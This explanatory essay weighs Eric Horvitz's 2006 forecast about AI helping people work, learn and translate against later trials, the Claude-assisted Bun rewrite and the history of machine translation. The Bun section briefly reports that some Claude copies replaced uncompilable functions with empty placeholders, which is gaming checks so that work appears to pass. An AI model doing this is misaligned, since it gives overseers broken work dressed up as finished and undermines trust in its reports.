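# Forecasts that intelligent computers will translate languages and make scientific discoveries within fifty years

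## What was forecast in 2006 for the year 2056

Since the late 1940s, when the first electronic computers came into use, scientists and engineers have forecast that machines would translate between human languages and make scientific discoveries. Many gave dates, and a good number of those dates have passed. Machine translation has become an everyday service. Whether a machine can make a discovery of its own is more disputed, partly because people mean different things by the phrase.

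The computer scientist Eric Horvitz made a short forecast of this kind in the British magazine New Scientist on 18 November 2006. He was then a senior scientist in Microsoft's research division and the incoming president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). For its fiftieth anniversary, the magazine asked over 70 scientists what the biggest breakthrough of the next fifty years would be, according to its introduction to the collection, reposted in *Brilliant Minds on the Next 50 Years* (yijun, 2006).

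Horvitz did not pick one. In about 240 words Horvitz (2006), in *Eric Horvitz forecasts the future*, ran through some ten developments that he expected by 2056. Four of them concern help from machines, translation and discovery:

1. Within fifty years, reasoning systems that people perceive as "intelligent" will help them do their jobs, learn, teach, plan and decide.
2. Translation and interpretation systems will catalyse "unprecedented understanding and cooperation between people". (Interpretation is the translation of speech while the speaker is still talking.)
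3. Robotic scientists will serve as "companions in discovery", forming theories and seeking to confirm them.
4. By mid-century, the advances that people attribute to automated scientists will include "several world-changing breakthroughs".

"Automated scientist" now usually means a system that forms hypotheses, tests them or has someone else test them, and revises them based on the results, with little human direction. A robot scientist is an automated scientist that also runs the experiments itself. Horvitz uses "robotic" in one sentence and "automated" in the next, and seems to mean much the same by both.

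Horvitz also expected people to rank the computational revolution with the industrial one, to leave lasting digital records of their memories and lives, and to rely on computation to solve problems of energy, the environment and healthcare. He expected computing and biology to come together and produce surprises, "mainly good ones". The development he called "perhaps most important", ahead of discoveries by machines, was a better understanding of the mind as a kind of computation.

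### How much the wording commits him to

Horvitz gives no probabilities and says that almost everything he forecasts "will" happen. This is a little odd, because his doctoral research built AI systems on probability theory, as Horvitz (2024) recalls in *A Moment in Time for AI*. The format probably explains it, since magazines want bold predictions for an anniversary issue. In a comment under Hanson (2006), *Alas Amateur Futurism*, the economist Robin Hanson described the usual check on forecasters, which is to count how many of the forecasts someone made with 90% confidence came true. If about nine in ten did, the forecaster's confidence was well judged, or "calibrated". Nobody can run that check on Horvitz's text, because readers cannot tell whether he thought the breakthroughs near certain or merely more likely than not.

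He names no tests either, so anyone who wants to judge the forecast has to choose some. For the claim about help, the natural choice is a randomised trial. Researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a system, then compare the two groups' results. Since only chance decides who gets the system, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, and the system is the cause of any difference too large to be luck.

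Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure translation quality and many other abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare systems with each other or with humans. A high score shows that a system can do those tasks. It is weaker evidence that the system can do the messier work the tasks stand in for, and weaker still if its training data included the answers.

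Neither instrument can do much to test the claim about understanding between peoples, because there is no world without translation software to compare ours with. Horvitz describes the systems as a catalyst, so they need not be the sole cause. But he also calls the understanding and cooperation "unprecedented", which means they would have to rise above any earlier level, and he does not say how anyone would measure them.

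Horvitz does not say whether machines will replace translators, whether their output will match a professional's, or which languages they will translate. His forecast could come true if professionals keep all their present work and machines serve people who would never have hired a translator, or if no professional translators are left. He describes systems that "help", often in a "collaborative manner", and does not write that they will take over people's jobs. The forecast requires only that people perceive these systems as intelligent, so it does not depend on whether a machine can really think.

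Horvitz is less consistent about science. He first describes computers as companions in discovery, which suggests that they work beside human scientists, who presumably get most of the credit. In the next sentence, he forecasts that advances, some of them world-changing, will be attributed to automated scientists. Both could be true if a machine usually assists but occasionally makes a discovery itself. Or "attributed" may mean only that people credit the machine with an advance, however the work was actually divided. Horvitz does not say whose attribution counts, which matters because a company selling such a system has every reason to credit it generously.

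It would therefore overstate Horvitz's forecast to say that he expected computers to automate translation or become independent scientists. The weaker reading also fits his career. His biography in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *At the Foothills of an AI Era in Science* (2025) credits him with pioneering methods for collaboration between people and AI, in which each makes up for what the other lacks. His forecast of breakthroughs is harder to read modestly. It also has the earliest deadline, if "mid-century" means exactly 2050 rather than 2056.

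### The company the forecast kept

The psychologist Steven Pinker refused the magazine's invitation in print. The blog post *New Scientist* (2006) quotes him calling the exercise "an invitation to look foolish" and recalling the domed cities and nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners predicted fifty years before. He did offer to risk predictions about the next five to ten years. UPI's *Scientists look into crystal balls* (2006) called him probably the wisest of the group.

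At the other extreme, Frank Wilczek, a winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, expected engineers to move beyond chips that move electrons in two dimensions and build three-dimensional structures that assemble themselves and carry information in light and electron spin. After that, he wrote in a passage excerpted by the Foresight Institute, "machines with superhuman intelligence will become common". This forecast requires many machines that outdo people, whereas Horvitz's requires only systems that seem intelligent to their users. If Wilczek were right, most of what Horvitz forecast about help and discovery would follow easily, so Horvitz's forecast is more likely to come true but less informative.

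The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, also contributed, according to Mind Hacks' *NewSci's half century of big questions*. In an April 2005 lecture on the next fifty years, covered in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Brooks Forecasts Future of Robotic Technology* (2005), he had talked of robots taking on a larger part in people's lives. That is about as vague as anything in Horvitz. The research goals Brooks set out in May 2007 are more specific. According to the Kurzweil Library's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007), he wanted a machine to recognise objects as well as a 2-year-old, understand language as well as a 4-year-old, use its hands as well as a 6-year-old and understand social situations as well as an 8-year-old. Brooks attached no dates to these goals, but a psychologist could quickly design a test for each of them, which is not possible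 for a term like "world-changing".

Physicists hedged more than Horvitz did. In the texts that yijun reposted, Edward Witten wrote that string theory "may even be more or less understood by 2056" and called the prospects of particle physics "anyone's guess". Gerard 't Hooft described the theory he hoped for and added that most of his colleagues had good reasons to think it could not exist. The biologist Ellen Heber-Katz was less cautious than the physicists. Mail & Guardian's *2056* (2007) reports her forecast that lost fingers and toes would regrow within five to ten years and that whole-body replacement would be routine within fifty. Doctors could not regrow a finger by 2016, when the first of those periods ended, and the second runs until 2056.

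The collection had its critics at the time. Hanson complained that the public hears about the future from famous scientists, public intellectuals, salesmen and advocates, and hardly ever from analysts who spend their working lives on the question. Horvitz is one of the famous scientists, and his employer sells software. An anonymous commenter on Computational Complexity's *The Future of Science* (2006) complained that each scientist predicted the whole world would spend the next fifty years doing what that scientist had done for the last fifty. This is unkind but close to accurate for Horvitz, who holds a medical degree as well as a doctorate, had worked on systems that help doctors decide, and foresaw helpful systems and a union of computing with biology. The blog post *New Scientist looks forward* (2006) lists him among five contributors who expected the coming advances to occur where computing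 and biology meet.

Working in a field also helps people foresee what is coming in it. The complaint is strongest where a forecast goes beyond the forecaster's own expertise, as Horvitz's does on "understanding and cooperation between people".

### Translation and automated science in 2006

The leading translation programs in 2006 were statistical. They counted how often phrases in one language matched phrases in another across large collections of human translations, then used those counts to assemble the most likely translation of a new sentence. Google launched its first public service of this kind, which translated between Arabic and English, in April 2006. These programs could convey the gist of a news story but mistranslated much of the rest.

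Other uses of language were no further along. Peter Norvig was Google's director of research, and Silicon Republic describes him as the leader of the team that created Google Translate. *Who is Google's dir/research?* (Combs, 2006) passed on a summary of a Times of London article, published the day after the anniversary issue's date, in which Norvig called the search engines of the day "the very beginning of search". A year later, in an interview excerpted in Search Engine Land's *Google's Research Director Peter Norvig on the Future of Search*, he said that Google could return a fact for the query "population of Japan", but that answering a question written as a full English sentence with a full sentence was something "we're not doing yet".

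Automated science barely existed in 2006. The first robot scientist, which Ross King's group in Wales had described in 2004, chose and ran its own experiments on yeast, though on genes whose functions biologists already knew. Robots in general were clumsy. In *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, Spinney quotes Brooks as saying in 2005, "None of the robots manipulates the environment". A laboratory machine can avoid this problem because its plates and pipettes are always in the same place. Horvitz's forecast therefore built on work that researchers had already begun, but went far beyond it.

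### What Horvitz has said since

Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, prepared the slides *AI and Scientific Discovery* (Horvitz, 2024) for the US National Science Board in May 2024. They include a timeline of abilities that had reached "human parity", with machine translation dated 2018, twelve years after the forecast. Human parity means that stated judges rate the machine's translations no lower than human ones on a stated test. This benchmark result does not address the part of the forecast about cooperation between people.

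By then the technology had changed. Current systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With enough text, computing power and further training, such a program can translate, reason and write code, although its makers did not build it for any of these tasks in particular. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. In his June 2024 essay, Horvitz called the recent progress of neural networks, the wider family that includes transformers, an inflection point, and wrote that they were speeding up research in biology. He also conceded that researchers understand these systems poorly. The probabilistic programs of his youth had clear foundations, whereas scientists now have to study neural networks by experiment, much as they study nervous systems. He hoped for a better theory within a decade.

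On scientific discovery, he still says much what he said in 2006. In April 2025 he gave a talk at Stanford called "At the Foothills of an AI Era in Science", a title that reflects his view that this era was just beginning. Stanford's abstract for the talk describes AI generating hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data, much like the robotic scientists he once predicted would form and confirm theories. He drew his examples from materials science and biology and attributed the progress to fast, large-scale cycles of generating and testing candidates. Agents now run many such cycles. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as search, code or laboratory equipment. It uses the result of each step to choose the next, so it can try another idea when one fails.

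Horvitz is least satisfied with how computers help people work and learn, which might look like the easiest part of the forecast. According to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025), he worried at MIT on 29 October 2025 that AI was weakening people's agency and creativity. He argued that current systems could not accurately infer what people want or make decisions for them. In his example, a tool that writes a whole essay takes the work away from the writer, while one that suggests changes to a draft does not. He thought that "someday" there would be tools designed much more to support people in what they want to do. He evidently did not think that the usual product in 2025 matched his 2006 description of systems that serve in an "elegant, often collaborative manner".

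At the same event he made a new fifty-year forecast, perhaps only as a joke, that people in 2075 would see today's transformers as people now see the Franklin stove, an iron fireplace that Benjamin Franklin designed in the 1740s, which was a real improvement in its day but is now a museum piece. For the next ten or twenty years, he hoped for models of how diseases such as cancer work, and for simulated cells on which biologists could run quick experiments.

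In his talk at Stanford in February 2026, he looked further ahead. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) reports that he compared AI with steam power and electricity, which societies took decades to reorganise around, and expected its full effects to stay unclear for decades. He said that even twenty years from now, the transformation would still be fairly fast. That would be 2046, close to his old deadline for the breakthroughs. The comparison with steam repeats the one with the industrial revolution that opened the 2006 text, but neither newspaper reports that he revisited or assessed the old forecast.

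He predicted that within the lifetime of the current generation, "AI breakthroughs" would lead to cures for neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's and ALS, or at least to treatments that keep them in check. A cure for Alzheimer's would be world-changing by almost any standard. It is still as unclear as it was in 2006 whether such a cure would count as the work of an automated scientist, because an "AI breakthrough" could be made by a machine or by people using one.

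## Machines that help people work, learn and plan

Horvitz's first claim was that by 2056, systems that people perceive as intelligent would help them do their jobs, learn, teach, plan and decide. Many people already use such systems, though use alone does not show that the claim has been met. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite an OpenAI figure of more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. People of college age write almost half of the messages users send it, and over a quarter of those concern learning.

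These figures measure popularity, which is weak evidence that a product helps people. They may keep using it because it is pleasant or saves them effort, and they can be badly wrong about whether they work better with it.

Assistance here means that people achieve measurably better results with a system than similar people do without it. The people compared must be similar because early users of a tool tend to differ from everyone else. A keen student who gets good marks after using an AI tutor, for example, might have got them anyway. Assistance also differs from automation, in which the system does the job without a person. A program that suggests replies to a support agent assists the agent, while a chatbot that answers customers by itself automates the agent's work. Horvitz forecast that machines would help people, so pure automation would not count towards this claim.

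Researchers can measure assistance in three ways, and the results can conflict. Assisted output is what people get done with the system. Unaided skill is what they can do after it is taken away. Error-catching is how good their decisions are when the system is wrong. An employer who pays for closed support tickets may care only about output, while a mathematics teacher cares mostly about unaided skill. Pilots need all three. The US Federal Aviation Administration once advised them to use autopilot less so they would keep the skill to fly when it fails.

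### Work

The best-known study of how AI assistance affects workers' output is *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review, reports that newer and less skilled workers gained most, while the most skilled gained little or nothing. It also reports that customers were happier and fewer agents left their jobs. The economists' explanation is that the assistant passes on the best agents' habits to the others, which would explain why the best agents had little to gain.

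This was not a randomised trial, so the estimate would be too high if managers had given the assistant first to teams that were already improving. The result may also not apply to other support work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI improved agents' conversations with customers but not how well agents resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers.

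Experts at difficult work were the subject of a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with about 1.1 million lines of code each. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a virtual coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. The researchers then calculated the change in working time:

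change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had expected larger savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown is odd because programmers who were allowed to use AI did not have to. Someone who always knew when it would help could have used it only on those tasks and lost no time. If the result is right, these programmers used AI on tasks where it slowed them down, perhaps because they believed it was making them faster.

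Newer AI tools probably no longer slow programmers down. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 38% less time to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

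METR distrusts these numbers mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that any later trial will also face. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that were assigned by coin flip to be done without it. The tasks on which AI helps most were therefore missing, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also put some people off, and programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

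Newer models have not overtaken the finding that programmers are poor judges of their own speed. A programmer's report of being twice as fast is still weak evidence, and a faster programmer may also be passing work on to colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the gains for individuals had held up, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster. The data had no control group, so AI may not be the whole cause.

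Some of the work people now do with agents is so large that the lack of a control group matters less. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case from May 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. It was written in the programming language Zig and suffered from crashes and memory leaks, many caused by the kinds of mistakes that the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects. Sumner thinks that translating all 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and that he would never have done it. He translated them in 11 days with Anthropic's language model Claude.

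Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn Zig patterns into Rust ones, which Claude wrote up as a guide. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked only for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. When the first full version produced around 16,000 compiler errors, the copies divided those up too. Sumner accepted the result once it passed Bun's existing tests, more than a million individual checks, on all six types of computer Bun supports. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

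Claude wrote the code, but the case narrowly fits the definition of assistance rather than automation, because Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading Claude's output. Early on, copies of Claude working in the same folder kept interfering with each other's files. Later, some of them tried to fix functions that would not compile by replacing them with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed both problems and changed the instructions.

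Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model, so he has an interest in the story. But Willison (2026) checked part of it by looking inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He found a version of Bun that the project had not yet formally released, as Sumner's account implied. The estimate of three engineers for a year is a guess, but even if it is ten times too high, one person did nearly four months' work in 11 days. However, the task suited the method unusually well, because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do and the tests already existed.

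It is harder to establish how common such days are. Epoch AI, a research group, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes estimated to take more than 24 hours to reproduce. These estimates may be inaccurate, and people who build coding agents are presumably better than most at using them.

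### Learning

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in mathematics lessons. They reported the experiment in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) and described its design in an earlier working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a short exam with no books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

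The classes differed only in the practice period. Some had their books and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was instructed to give hints rather than the whole answer. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and common mistakes.

| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
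|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Pupils with GPT Base scored about 50% higher in practice, but 17% lower in the exam, than pupils who practised without AI. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Again people misjudged the effect. The GPT Base group did not think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

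One could argue that a pupil who does better with the tool and worse without it has still been helped to learn, because the tool will always be there. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. This argument was weak in 2023, because GPT-4 gave the correct answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time, and a pupil who could not do the mathematics could not tell which answers were right. It is stronger now because today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics.

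GPT Base helped pupils with their exercises, but in this trial it hindered their learning. Their higher scores with the tool do not support Horvitz's forecast that machines would help people learn. He listed learning separately from doing a job, and counting those scores as learning would ignore that distinction.

A more accurate model might not have fixed this. Bastani's team examined whether the wrong answers had misled pupils in the exam and concluded that the main problem was that pupils asked for solutions and so skipped the thinking. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested something close to a tutor that is always right. They gave adults fraction problems with help from GPT-5, which had the correct solution to each problem in its instructions, then removed that help without warning for the last three problems.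 In the first experiment, people who had been given AI help solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone.

The researchers saw a flaw in that comparison. They had dropped everyone who failed too many of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could solve those problems with its help and stay in. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they screened participants with a test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank but was still unlikely to be chance: people who had been given AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for those who had not. Most of the gap came from the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in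 other ways.

Trials of tutors that teachers had carefully built had better results. In a Harvard physics course in autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues had 194 students take one lesson in class and one at home with an AI tutor, in consecutive weeks. Half began with each method, so the researchers could compare each student's results under both. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports preliminary average scores of 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, with learning gains about twice as large. The class was a demanding comparison, since its students solved problems together with feedback from the lecturer. KQED notes that the tutor was instructed to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. But two lessons show little about what students remember months later, and Harvard students may be unusually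 good at studying alone.

Contractor and Reyes tested the ordinary chatbot that most students use. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in Vermont, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the group allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, with about 54% correct against 50%. This result may differ from the Turkish one because most of these students had asked the chatbot to explain things. The few who only had it write for them handed in much better essays but had lost that advantage a week later.

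The students also sorted themselves into these groups. Better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers decide how people use a tool, for instance by having it withhold answers. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them, steering people away from ready-made answers raised their later scores. So the harm in Turkey seems to have come from one common way of using AI. The OECD still used the Turkish trial to illustrate a warning about lasting learning in a 2026 report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*.

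The largest trial so far measured unaided skill over whole terms. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics. The researchers invited instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would suit their students, and a random draw decided which classes got the tools at once and which waited a term. Instructors built practice tutors, simulated companies to negotiate with, and coaches that answered questions with further questions. The researchers measured how each class's results on exams that allowed no AI had changed from earlier years, then compared the changes in classes that had the tools with those in classes still waiting.

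Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' marks vary. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about 63rd place out of 100, counting from the bottom. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59, because the study randomly assigned whole classes rather than individual students. The cause of the gain is also somewhat uncertain. Instructors in the AI classes had thought hard about where their students got stuck and had technical support from the research team, which might have helped a little over the term even without AI. Students were no more satisfied or engaged than before.

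Horvitz also expected machines to help people teach, and some machines now teach alone. In *StudentBench* (2026), Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues at the company Handshake AI tested an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Students worked with one of 13 AI tutors or with an expert human tutor over video, or they watched unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points compared with the unrelated videos, or nearly two more correct answers out of 27.

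Human tutors outperformed AI tutors by 0.58 points. The researchers had decided to call the two equivalent if the plausible range for this difference stayed within about four points either way, and it did, running from 2.18 points in favour of humans to 1.03 in favour of AI. The data could not establish equivalence on the verbal questions alone. One small model matched the human tutors and cost about 7 cents a session, while a human tutor charges around $75 an hour. The test came straight after an hour of coaching, so it did not measure lasting knowledge, but the human tutors were judged by the same test.

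Workers lose or gain skill in much the same way. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools scored substantially worse on a later test without it. They also cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If that holds up elsewhere, it is a problem for employers, since beginners' output rose most in customer support.

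### Planning and deciding

Making a plan and checking one are different tasks, and a puzzle with toy blocks shows why. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A player may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

A planner can check a plan by following it. A hasty planner might take the two parts of the goal in order, putting B on C and then A on B. The first move is legal because nothing is on B or C. But it leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three, so the second move is illegal and the plan fails. A working plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Checking it requires no insight because the planner only has to look at each of the three moves.

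Finding a plan gets harder as the number of blocks grows. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks in nearly 59 million. Taking every tower apart and building the new ones from the table always works, and with ten blocks it takes at most 18 moves. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Checking that a plan is the shortest is also much harder than checking that it works, because it means ruling out every shorter plan.

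This partly explains why the Bun rewrite succeeded. A translated program either passes a test or fails it, so the copies of Claude could retry thousands of times without asking Sumner. Bun's tests were very good but incomplete. After the new version had passed all of them, users and developers found 19 faults that the old version did not have, all since repaired. One came from a line that checked a condition and, in the same step, added a file to a list. In Zig that line always ran. The Rust line looked almost the same and worked in the test version of the program, but the Rust compiler removes such checks from the finished product to save time, so the file was not added to the list.

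Most plans that people make at work or at school, such as lesson plans, have no such test. In a second part of *StudentBench*, 51 expert tutors compared pairs of AI-written lesson plans for the same student, looking at whether each plan chose the right topics, ordered them sensibly and divided the hour well. In 2,028 comparisons, they clearly preferred some models' plans to others', and Anthropic's models ranked near the top. The tutors did not compare these plans with plans by human tutors, so the ranking does not show whether a teacher would plan better with one of these models than alone.

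The most telling measure of how a machine affects people's decisions is whether they catch its errors, and the Turkish trial tests this well. The practice problems counted towards pupils' final grades, so pupils had reason to decide carefully whether to trust an answer from GPT Base. Bastani's team measured how often GPT Base was wrong on each problem. Their statistical model implies that pupils with GPT Base would score about 36 points out of 100 higher than pupils without it on problems where it never erred, and about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. These figures are rough because they are the two ends of a straight line that the researchers fitted to the data. But pupils evidently accepted many wrong answers, including some on problems they might have solved correctly alone.

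Schoolchildren learning a topic are among the people least able to catch such mistakes. An experienced doctor or manager should do better, but the METR programmers were experts and misjudged even whether the tool was saving them time. More accurate models will reduce the number of bad decisions by giving bad advice less often. They may also lead people to check less, and so to miss more of the errors that remain.

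Thirty years before the deadline, the claim about jobs already holds for what people produce with a machine's help in some kinds of work, including customer support and software projects with thorough tests. The claims about learning and teaching hold by a stricter measure, what students can do without help, at least for university students whose teachers designed the tools. A chatbot that gives students the answers can still fail by that measure. For planning, the good evidence comes from work where a machine can check the result. The most doubtful part of the claim is that people make better decisions with these systems, because no trial described here shows that they reliably notice when the advice is wrong.

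## What fully automatic translation means, and the argument that it was impossible

Horvitz forecast that translation systems would bring peoples closer, but didn't say how good the translations would have to be. The quality needed depends on the use. A scientist deciding whether a Russian paper is worth reading needs only the gist, and can tolerate clumsy sentences and some errors. The translation of a contract or a drug leaflet has to be fit to publish, because readers will act on it without seeing the original. Most everyday use is undemanding. An article from the University of Edinburgh cites a 2022 survey of 1,200 people, in which only about 2% of the translations involved higher stakes, such as dealing with healthcare workers or the police.

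It also matters whether a person has corrected the machine's translation before anyone uses it, a step called post-editing. A publisher who claims to use machine translation may mean a program alone or a program with an editor. Taralej's *Ерата на AI* reports that the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit, translates Wikipedia articles with AI and has a translator check every sentence. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* reports a study of 119 articles in which translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Between 5% and 6% of the errors had changed the meaning of the original. Because of these corrections, the finished articles are poor evidence of what the program can do alone.

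Interpreting live speech has its own difficulties. The system has to recognise the words before it can translate them, and it often has to start before the sentence is complete. A German speaker may leave the main verb until the end, so the system must guess it or wait. Nobody has time to correct the translation. Phone apps now do all this in seconds, but Rodríguez Vicente and Vieira (2026) warn in *AI translators are getting more fluent* that fluent output does not guarantee that two people will understand each other.

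The Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the most ambitious goal for written text "fully automatic high-quality translation". He began working on machine translation at MIT in 1951 and believed that a year later he was still the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses "fully automatic" to mean that no person edits the text, and "high quality" to mean the standard of an average qualified translator. He knew that such translators make mistakes, and wrote that he was comparing only averages. A machine can therefore meet the standard even if it occasionally makes a serious mistake, but it can't meet it by producing one flawless page.

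### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel thought that full automation and high quality were incompatible, and that researchers had to give up one or the other. He made his case in an appendix, with a story about a small boy, John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. "The box was in the pen", the story continues, and John is very happy. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure in which small children play. Every competent reader of English sees at once that this one is a playpen. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. His argument has four premises:

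1. Fully automatic high-quality translation must be as reliable as the work of an average qualified translator.
2. To be that reliable, a translator has to settle the meaning of words like "pen", which are ambiguous alone but clear to any reader where they stand.
3. Grammar, dictionaries and the neighbouring words do not always settle it. Readers also use their knowledge of the world, in this case that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens.
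4. Nobody can give a machine this knowledge.

If all four are true, a machine's translations will need a human post-editor whenever quality matters.

Bar-Hillel aimed the premise about neighbouring words at Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver argued that anyone who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word could tell what it meant. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, for whom people write books, but that Weaver had no grounds for extending it to computers. A machine could have the whole story about John in its memory and still lack the fact about sizes.

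Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should then give the machine the facts. He called this "utterly chimerical", since it would require a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. He accepted that a machine might make such inferences too, but knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw them when a person would.

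The argument is weakest on how often words like "pen" cause this problem. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea, and that a whole scientific article might contain no such word. He thought it was enough that they occur sometimes, but his own standard compared averages, so their frequency matters. A machine that got one "pen" wrong in every hundred pages, and otherwise made fewer mistakes than a tired professional, could still match the professional overall.

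He had better evidence that the machines of 1960 were far from that point. He estimated that in a typical Russian scientific sentence of twenty words, the best methods would leave five or six words with several possible English renderings. Even four words with three renderings each allow 81 versions of the sentence. Choosing among the remaining versions was the hardest part, though researchers who had started from tens of thousands felt that they had nearly finished.

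### The ALPAC report

Soon after Bar-Hillel asked whether high-quality, fully automatic translation was possible, an American committee considered whether machine translation was worth paying for. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had supported the research for about a decade. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) took machine translation to mean producing useful text without human editing. It concluded that nobody had yet done this for general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

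The quality was poor. In tests on physics texts, people scored 29% lower on comprehension and read 21% more slowly with unedited machine output than with a human translation. Post-editing cut the comprehension gap to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences. The committee printed samples from four systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. One translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another produced "cages of different fabrics" instead of "cells of different tissues", because Russian uses one word for both "cell" and "cage" and another for both "tissue" and "fabric".

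The machines did not save money either. The US Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for post-edited machine translation, $40 for translation by its own staff and $33 for outside contractors. A government translation service, the Joint Publications Research Service, charged $16 per 1,000 English words for work that experts judged better. It promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document spent 109 days in the Air Force's machine system, mostly because of editing, production and queues.

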